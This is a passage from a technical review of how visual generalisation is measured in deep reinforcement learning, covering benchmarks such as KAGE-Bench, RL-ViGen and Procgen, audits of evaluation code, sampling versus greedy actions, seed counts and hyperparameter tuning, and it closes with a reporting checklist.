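| SODA, overlay | 826 | 810 | 442 |
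| SVEA, convolution | 895 | 687 | Not reported |
| SVEA, overlay | 889 | 848 | 468 |

Hansen and Wang suggest that convolution covers fewer kinds of variation than blending in a photograph, which alters colours along with everything else in the image. Convolution leaves out, for example, changes of texture and changes of colour in one part of the image. If so, the augmentation needs to cover the test change, and a broad augmentation can do that without resembling it. Even blending in photographs has limits, because scores roughly halved when the video also replaced the floor.

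Hansen and Wang also fed altered images directly into SAC, which separates the effect of the images from the effect of how SODA uses them. On the video-sky test, SAC with random cropping averaged 521. Adding overlays directly raised this to 743, and SODA with overlays reached 810. Adding convolution directly lowered it to 277, while SODA with convolution scored 583. Most of the gain from overlays therefore came without SODA, which helped more with convolution, the augmentation that harmed training when added directly.

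An augmentation that imitates only part of the shift can still fail. In a task where a simulated robot arm pushes a cube, the test changed the colours, camera, lighting and textures, but convolution imitates only the colour change. Plain SAC scored 7.2 on this test. SODA with convolution scored 1.4, although it had learned the original task as well as SAC had. SODA with overlays scored 18.0.

### Rain, new cameras and new robots

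*RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested eight algorithms on a wider range of changes, in five kinds of task: indoor navigation, driving, work with a robot hand or a robot arm, and walking. The tests changed the scene's appearance and structure, the lighting, the camera and the robot's body. No algorithm did best everywhere. The paper gives most of the scores as charts, so the comparison below only ranks the algorithms.

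| Change at test | Best method | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Restyled rooms, seen in first person | PIE-G | Starts from layers trained on labelled photographs |
| Weather and light while driving | SRM | Randomly removes coarse or fine detail from training images |
| A very different camera position | SGQN | Trains the network to rely on the pixels that matter most to its decision |
| Narrow roads, tunnels and roundabouts | None did well | |
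| A different robot arm | None did well | |

Each method handled some changes well and others badly. SGQN kept working when the camera moved a long way, while nearly every other method failed. But it did badly in driving and indoor navigation, where the agent's body is not in the picture, and in a walking test where the robot's colour blended into its surroundings. SRM coped with static lighting changes but not with moving video backgrounds. PIE-G was weaker in dark driving scenes, which contain little of the fine detail found in ordinary photographs.

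The two changes on which every method failed affect control as well as appearance, since a different arm moves differently and a roundabout requires different steering. Yuan and colleagues make the same point. This limits what any image augmentation could have achieved on those changes.

In the driving test, DrQ coped with new weather to some extent, but this may not be evidence that it generalised. Yuan and colleagues suspect that its policy had collapsed into choosing similar actions whatever the image showed. New weather would then have little effect on its actions, just as new traffic could not change the actions of the Freeway agent that always moved straight up.

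### One visual setting at a time

KAGE-Bench, which Cherepanov and colleagues released in January 2026, isolates visual changes much more strictly. It has 34 pairs of environments, and the two environments in each pair differ in exactly one visual setting. All of them use the same simple platformer, in which the agent runs and jumps to the right for 500 steps. The agent is rewarded for covering new ground and penalised for each jump and each step without progress. It succeeds if it covers a distance of 490, which is close to the maximum.

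This design is what allows a drop in score to be pinned on a cause. By Cherepanov and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, a change of graphics amounts to a change of policy. For one trained policy π and two visual settings ξ and ξ′,

J(π; ξ) − J(π; ξ′) = J(π_ξ) − J(π_ξ′)

where J is the expected return and both terms on the right refer to the same underlying game. The physics and rewards cancel out. If only the background differs between ξ and ξ′, the whole difference comes from how the network reacts to the background. The PPO agents in the main experiment see a single frame and have no memory, as the theorem requires.

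Cherepanov and colleagues trained ten agents per pair for 25 million steps each. The table gives the average success rates.

| What changed | Pairs | Success, familiar look | Success, new look | Fall in success | Fall in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters (brightness, hue, noise and so on) | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8% | 11.7% |
| Added lights | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5% | 20.8% |
| Colour of the platforms | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% | 4.0% |
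| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3% | 30.5% |
| Distracting objects | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9% | 4.0% |
| The agent's own appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1% | 2.4% |

The success rates make some of these failures look more complete than they were. Removing all colour cut the success rate from 1.00 to 0.02, but the agents still covered a distance of 436 out of the required 490. A noisy background reduced the distance far more, from 456 to 124.

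A policy that always presses right and jump succeeds 59 per cent of the time. Four of the six average success rates under visual changes are clearly lower. However, that policy's return is about −5,000, because each jump is penalised, while the trained agents averaged around −650 even with the filters. The trained agents had kept some of their skill, so success rate and return need to be considered together.

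The average for backgrounds combines two very different sets of results. In the five pairs where the agent trained on plain black, success fell by 92 to 99 per cent on other backgrounds, but in the five where it trained on coloured backgrounds or pictures, success fell by at most 19 per cent. An agent trained on three pictures did as well on a fourth as on the originals. A little variety in training therefore helped more than any of the regularisers tested on new CoinRun backgrounds, although the games are different.

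The effect of distracting objects also depends on the details. Adding characters drawn from 27 designs had no effect when they stayed at fixed places in the level. Adding seven moving shapes identical to the agent cut success from 0.75 to 0.06, presumably because the network could no longer distinguish the agent from the other shapes.

The ranking of the six kinds of change is therefore specific to these pairs. There is no way to tell whether rotating every hue by 180 degrees is a bigger change than replacing a skeleton with a clown, and the platform result comes from only one pair. Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs after seeing how PPO performed on them, and they warn against treating the ranking as universal.

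Their scoring is also generous. They record each run's best score at any point in training, separately for the familiar and the new look, so the two scores may come from different stages of the same agent's training. Someone deploying an agent could not choose the stage that scores best on a look they had never seen, so they would probably see a larger drop.

### Coloured patches and red platforms

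Cherepanov and colleagues then took eight of the hardest pairs and trained PPO on images with randomly coloured patches, similar to the Cutout augmentation in CoinRun. The table shows returns with the new visuals. A return of about −10 is nearly perfect.

| New look | Plain PPO | PPO with coloured patches |
|---|---|---|
| Noise as background | −1,979 | −304 |
| Purple background | −1,489 | −261 |
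| Seven shapes identical to the agent | −618 | −191 |
| Brightness at maximum | −632 | −323 |
| Light at the centre of the screen | −1,071 | −577 |
| Four added lights | −757 | −535 |
| Hue turned by 180 degrees | −856 | −683 |
| Red platforms instead of cyan | −280 | −605 |

The patches helped most against unfamiliar backgrounds and stray shapes, which, like the patches, give part of the screen the wrong colour. They helped least against a change of hue, which alters every pixel, and success rose only from 0.01 to 0.03. Part of the improvement comes from better learning, because every agent with patches mastered the task with its familiar look, while some plain PPO runs never did.

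With red platforms, the patches reduced success from 0.32 to 0.04. Cherepanov and colleagues don't explain this drop. One possibility is that random patches teach the network to ignore every colour except the cyan of the ground. The network would then cope with a purple sky but fail to recognise a red floor.

Agents trained with augmentations that move the image succeeded only about 1 per cent of the time, even with the familiar look. These were PPO with random cropping and resizing, and DrQ and SVEA, which shift the image at random. Cherepanov and colleagues think that the agent needs exact screen positions to time its jumps, and some crops remove the character from view. The PPO result is the best evidence for this, since PPO learned well with patches. DrQ and SVEA also differ from PPO in their learning algorithm and code, so their failure may have another cause. In Procgen, by contrast,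 cropping was often the most useful augmentation.

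## Audits of how generalisation is measured

An agent that has learned nothing still scores some points, and in some games quite a lot. In 2026, Keshari trained PPO agents on eight Procgen games and measured the random floor, which is the return of a uniformly random policy, on the same levels with the same evaluation code. Each game had six training runs of 8 million steps, three for each of two networks, with the usual 200 training levels. The table gives returns on held-out levels. The "blind" column repeats Cobbe and colleagues' constants for agents trained without seeing the screen. These come from a different set-up, so they are only a rough guide.

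| Game | Random | Blind | Trained, sampled | Trained, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 2.5 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | −1.5 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 1.5 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 1 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 0.5 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.5 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 3.5 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

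### Sampled and greedy actions

A trained agent can either draw each action at random from its policy's probabilities (sampling) or always take the most probable one (greedy action). The last two columns show scores for the same trained networks under these two methods. In Miner, the agent scored five times the random floor when it sampled, but below the floor in all six runs when it acted greedily.

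Suppose a Miner agent stands next to a wall and gives the useless move into the wall a probability of 0.3, slightly more than any other action. The greedy agent walks into the wall, sees the same screen, and repeats the move until time runs out. The sampling agent has a 0.3¹⁰ chance, about 6 in a million, of making that move ten times in a row. Keshari considers such repetition a plausible cause of the low greedy scores but did not isolate its effect.

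Another possible cause is that several of Procgen's fifteen actions do the same thing. In Miner, three of them move left. If each has a probability of 0.2 and "up" has 0.3, an agent that samples its actions moves left twice as often as up, but a greedy agent moves up. Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the best. The Miner score stayed below the floor, at 0.47, and the change did not significantly help in any of the eight games, so split probabilities are probably not the main cause.

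Choosing actions greedily scored higher than sampling them in all six FruitBot runs and five of six BossFight runs. A policy that already favours the right action loses points whenever it samples a different one. Ghosh and colleagues' theory explains why randomness can be best when the agent is unsure. These results suggest that the benefit depends on the game, so no fixed correction converts a sampled score into a greedy one.

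### Near chance in Heist

Each Heist level gives a return of either 10 or 0, so the mean returns imply that the sampling agent solved about 29 per cent of new levels and random play solved about 32 per cent. The agent's mean return was 0.27 lower, with a 95 per cent interval for the difference from −0.86 to 0.31. These data do not show that the trained agent differs from random play, but they are too noisy to establish that the two are equally good.

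Keshari then trained new Heist agents for 25 million steps. They averaged 6.94 on the training levels, where random play scores 3.54, but only 3.00 on new ones. The generalisation gap grew from 1.54 to 3.94, almost entirely because the agents played better on the training levels. The simplest explanation is that they learned routes through the 200 training mazes, which don't help in new ones, but Keshari did not examine what they had memorised. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so training length was not the only change.

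In these longer runs, the standard IMPALA network had a generalisation gap of 4.47, and a variant that combines image features at several scales had a gap of 3.41. The difference is statistically clear, but it is weak evidence that the variant generalises better, because the two networks scored about 2.7 and 3.3 on new levels, on either side of a random policy's score of 3.15.

Random play is a low bar, and a simple scripted policy, like the single repeated action in Freeway, can be a stricter test. Sampling agents clearly beat random play in five of the eight games, including Dodgeball, where they scored 1.09 and a blind agent scored 1.5. In CoinRun they solved 57 per cent of new levels, while Kanagawa and Kaneko's policy, which moves or jumps right without looking, finished about 62 per cent, though perhaps on a different mix of levels.

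### Twelve codebases

Keshari also read the released evaluation code of twelve Procgen projects published between 2019 and 2025, including those for mixreg, UCB-DrAC, Impoola and IBAC with SNI. Eleven test on held-out levels, while the code for the twelfth, PPG, trains on the full range of levels.

All eleven sample the actions of their policy-gradient agents (agents such as PPO that learn action probabilities directly). Only UCB-DrAC and Impoola choose sampling explicitly in their evaluation code. Of the other nine, three inherit it from a default setting and six reuse the sampling step from training. Sampling is reasonable because it tests the policy that the algorithm trained, but readers of the papers may not know that a greedy agent could have scored very differently.

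Six of the eleven projects report a running average of test scores collected during training. This average mixes scores from several versions of the policy, so it does not describe the final agent. All six calculate training scores in the same way, so their training and test scores are at least comparable. IBAC with SNI is one of the six, so the averaging does not explain why it appeared to score twice as well on new Heist levels as on training levels when Raileanu and colleagues ran it.

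Keshari does not claim that any published score is wrong. The audit covers released code, which may differ from what the researchers ran, and Keshari did not measure how far running averages differ from final scores. Most of the experimental runs lasted about a third of the standard 25 million steps, and the agents were weaker than usual, partly because the training code did not normalise rewards. Half-trained policies are less decisive, so the choice between sampling and greedy action can affect their scores more. With six runs per game, the BigFish and BossFight results were inconclusive, even though every run beat the floor. The Heist result is less likely to be due to short training, because greedy agents still scored only 0.92 after 25 million steps, far below the floor.

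### One step off the usual path

Whereas held-out levels test an agent in new places, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how an agent copes when one detail of its training game changes. They used Amidar, in which the player walks along the lines of a grid, scores for each new segment and must avoid five enemies. The game always starts the same way, and the enemies follow a fixed timetable.

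They trained a version of DQN on a rebuilt copy of the game and tested it in two kinds of unfamiliar state. Some were states that the agent could have reached but normally would not. To produce these, the researchers let the agent play for 100 to 900 steps and then made it take 10 or 20 random actions, or handed it a game that a person or another trained agent had been playing. The others were states that no sequence of moves from the usual start could produce:

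| Change before the game starts | Score of an agent trained with the change, as % of normal |
|---|---|
| One line segment added | 94 |
| Player starts somewhere else | 90 |
| One to four segments already filled in | 77 |
| One enemy moved 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74 |
| One to four enemies removed | 14 |

The percentages help separate a hard test from a failure to generalise. An agent can learn to play well from a different starting place, so a low score there by the original agent suggests a failure to generalise. Removing enemies ought to make the game easier, yet an agent trained without them scored only 14 per cent of normal, which makes that test difficult to interpret.

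The original agent did badly. In one example, filling in a single segment cut its reward by a factor of ten, although the level was now closer to completion. With filled segments or a new starting place, it mostly stood still and often died without completing a segment. Witty and colleagues also measured how wrong the agent was about its prospects:

error(s) = v̂(s) − v_π(s)

Here v̂(s) is the return the network predicts from state *s*, and v_π(s) is the return the agent then gets. If the network predicts 20 points and the agent collects 5, the error is 15. This measure is more informative than the score alone, because a low score may just mean that little reward was available. In the ordinary game, the errors were small and fell on both sides of zero. In the unfamiliar states, the agent always overestimated its return.

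Starting each training game with up to 50 random actions nearly doubled the score in the impossible states and in games the agent took over from human players. This agrees with Cobbe and colleagues' finding that random actions helped more than weight decay or dropout in CoinRun. Halving the size of the fully connected layers also helped, as did stopping training early, though only slightly. Bigger networks did better in the Procgen experiments, but those agents trained on hundreds of levels. Training on one game with one fixed start is close to the worst case for memorisation, so this experiment is better evidence about agents trained on a single Atari game than about those trained on many levels.

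### What a random seed leaves out

Kirk and colleagues object to relying entirely on benchmarks like Procgen, where a seed determines everything about a level. The experimenter's only real choice is how many levels to train on. Each new level differs in several ways at once, so finding out which kind of generalisation a method improved would require labelling the generated levels or taking the generator apart.

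Mohanty and colleagues note that some Procgen games draw on a larger pool of artwork and backgrounds than others. A regulariser that helps agents handle changes in appearance might therefore look like a better general method only because the suite contains more games with varied artwork.

Cobbe and colleagues had already argued for varying everything at once. A Procgen agent needs a policy that is "robust across all axes of variation", so a researcher cannot do well by preparing for a single change. Random convolution helped Hansen and colleagues' agents far more with new colours than with video backgrounds, so a benchmark that tested only colours would have overstated how well the method generalises.

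This is a good defence of Procgen as a check on broad claims, but it does not answer the objection about causes, because an average over many simultaneous changes cannot show that an agent has learned to recombine what it knows. Kirk and colleagues recommend mixing the two approaches, with a program generating some low-level part of the environment while the experimenter controls many of the features that vary. Their example is Obstacle Tower, which generates its floor plans but lets the user set the visual style. *C-Procgen* (2023) likewise adds adjustable settings to all sixteen Procgen games, so an experimenter could keep the familiar games and change one thing at a time.

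### How many training runs are enough

Two runs of the same algorithm can produce very different agents. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that researchers typically report 3 to 10 runs. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples of runs as if each sample were a separate paper. They needed 50 to 100 runs to estimate an algorithm's median score across games reliably.

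They also reanalysed the Procgen scores behind Raileanu and Fergus's comparison, with ten runs per game. For two methods X and Y and M games, they estimated

P(X beats Y) = (1/M) Σₘ P(Xₘ > Yₘ)

which is the chance that a run of X beats a run of Y on a randomly chosen game. A value of 50 per cent means a coin toss. UCB-DrAC had a 40 to 50 per cent chance of beating prioritised level replay, although its average relative to PPO was higher. Several other published improvements came out at only 50 to 70 per cent. The measure ignores the size of a win, so a method with a huge gain in two games and none elsewhere can look weaker on it than on an average.

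Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval around each overall score. If each game has ten runs, a program draws ten at random from each game, allowing repeats, and computes the overall score from them. It repeats this thousands of times, and the interval is the range covered by the middle 95 per cent of the resulting scores. This works reasonably well with ten runs per game, but with three the interval tends to be too narrow.

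On single tasks, confidence intervals computed from a few runs can be misleading. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with DQN on a small navigation task, in which four of the several kinds of interval computed from 10 runs missed the average over 250 runs. About 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals in that example. In *CRAX* (2026), Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on tasks where simulated robots must avoid hazards. On average, the 95 per cent interval extended above and below the mean by about 90 per cent of its value with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

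The figures for these games won't carry over exactly to Procgen. But Cobbe and colleagues' comparison of network widths on Procgen used three seeds, as did Igl and colleagues' CoinRun experiment and the tests of the polynomial penalty. Small differences in those results could easily disappear with more runs.

More runs do not make results comparable if the scores are calculated differently. The published result for CURL, an Atari agent, relied on best scores instead of final ones. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older agent, DER, the same way, it scored far above CURL's published result. KAGE-Bench also records each run's best score, so its numbers are not comparable with scores from the end of training.

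Even the choice of test levels adds noise. When Keshari evaluated the same Heist agents, trained for 25 million steps, on three random draws of levels, the p-value for the difference between the two networks' held-out scores ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the draw.

### Tuning on the test

If a researcher tries 25 equally good strengths of a regulariser, with five runs each, and keeps the one with the best test score, luck alone will make it look better than it is by about 0.9 standard deviations of a single run. Farebrother and colleagues chose their settings partly by scores on two Freeway modes that they also reported as tests, and Lu and colleagues appear to have chosen the strength of their bottleneck by its test performance. Some of the gains in both papers may therefore come from luck in selection.

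*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) measured how much worse tuned settings can perform when only the random seed changes. In Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum where lower scores are better, an automatic search method called DEHB found settings that scored 79 on its five tuning seeds but 465 on new seeds. In BigFish, another search method did about five times worse on new seeds than on its tuning seeds.

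The amount of tuning also affects comparisons between methods. Eimer and colleagues report that IDAAC's settings came from 810 training runs, while DEHB found settings that ranked slightly ahead on three Procgen games with 64 runs. They recommend equal tuning budgets, because a baseline tuned less than the new method would look worse for that reason alone. They also recommend separate seeds for tuning and testing, and tuning on the training setting. This is easy in Procgen, where a third set of levels can readily be generated.

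The choice of games for tuning has a similar effect. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments that tuned on a subset of six environments and tested on all six. The conclusions varied more with two tuning environments than with three, and more still with only three seeds. Igl and colleagues tuned their bottleneck on a single game, CoinRun, which may partly explain why it did so poorly on most of the others.

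### What to report

A claim that a method transfers better should come with:

- the scores on training and held-out levels, as well as the gap between them;
- the random floor on both sets of levels, and the score of a blind or scripted policy if there is one;
- whether the agent sampled its actions or acted greedily, and which saved version of it took the test;
- the score of every training run, with an interval for the difference from the baseline;
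- the levels and seeds used for tuning, and how many tuning runs each method had;
- for a claim about one kind of shift, a test that changes only that.
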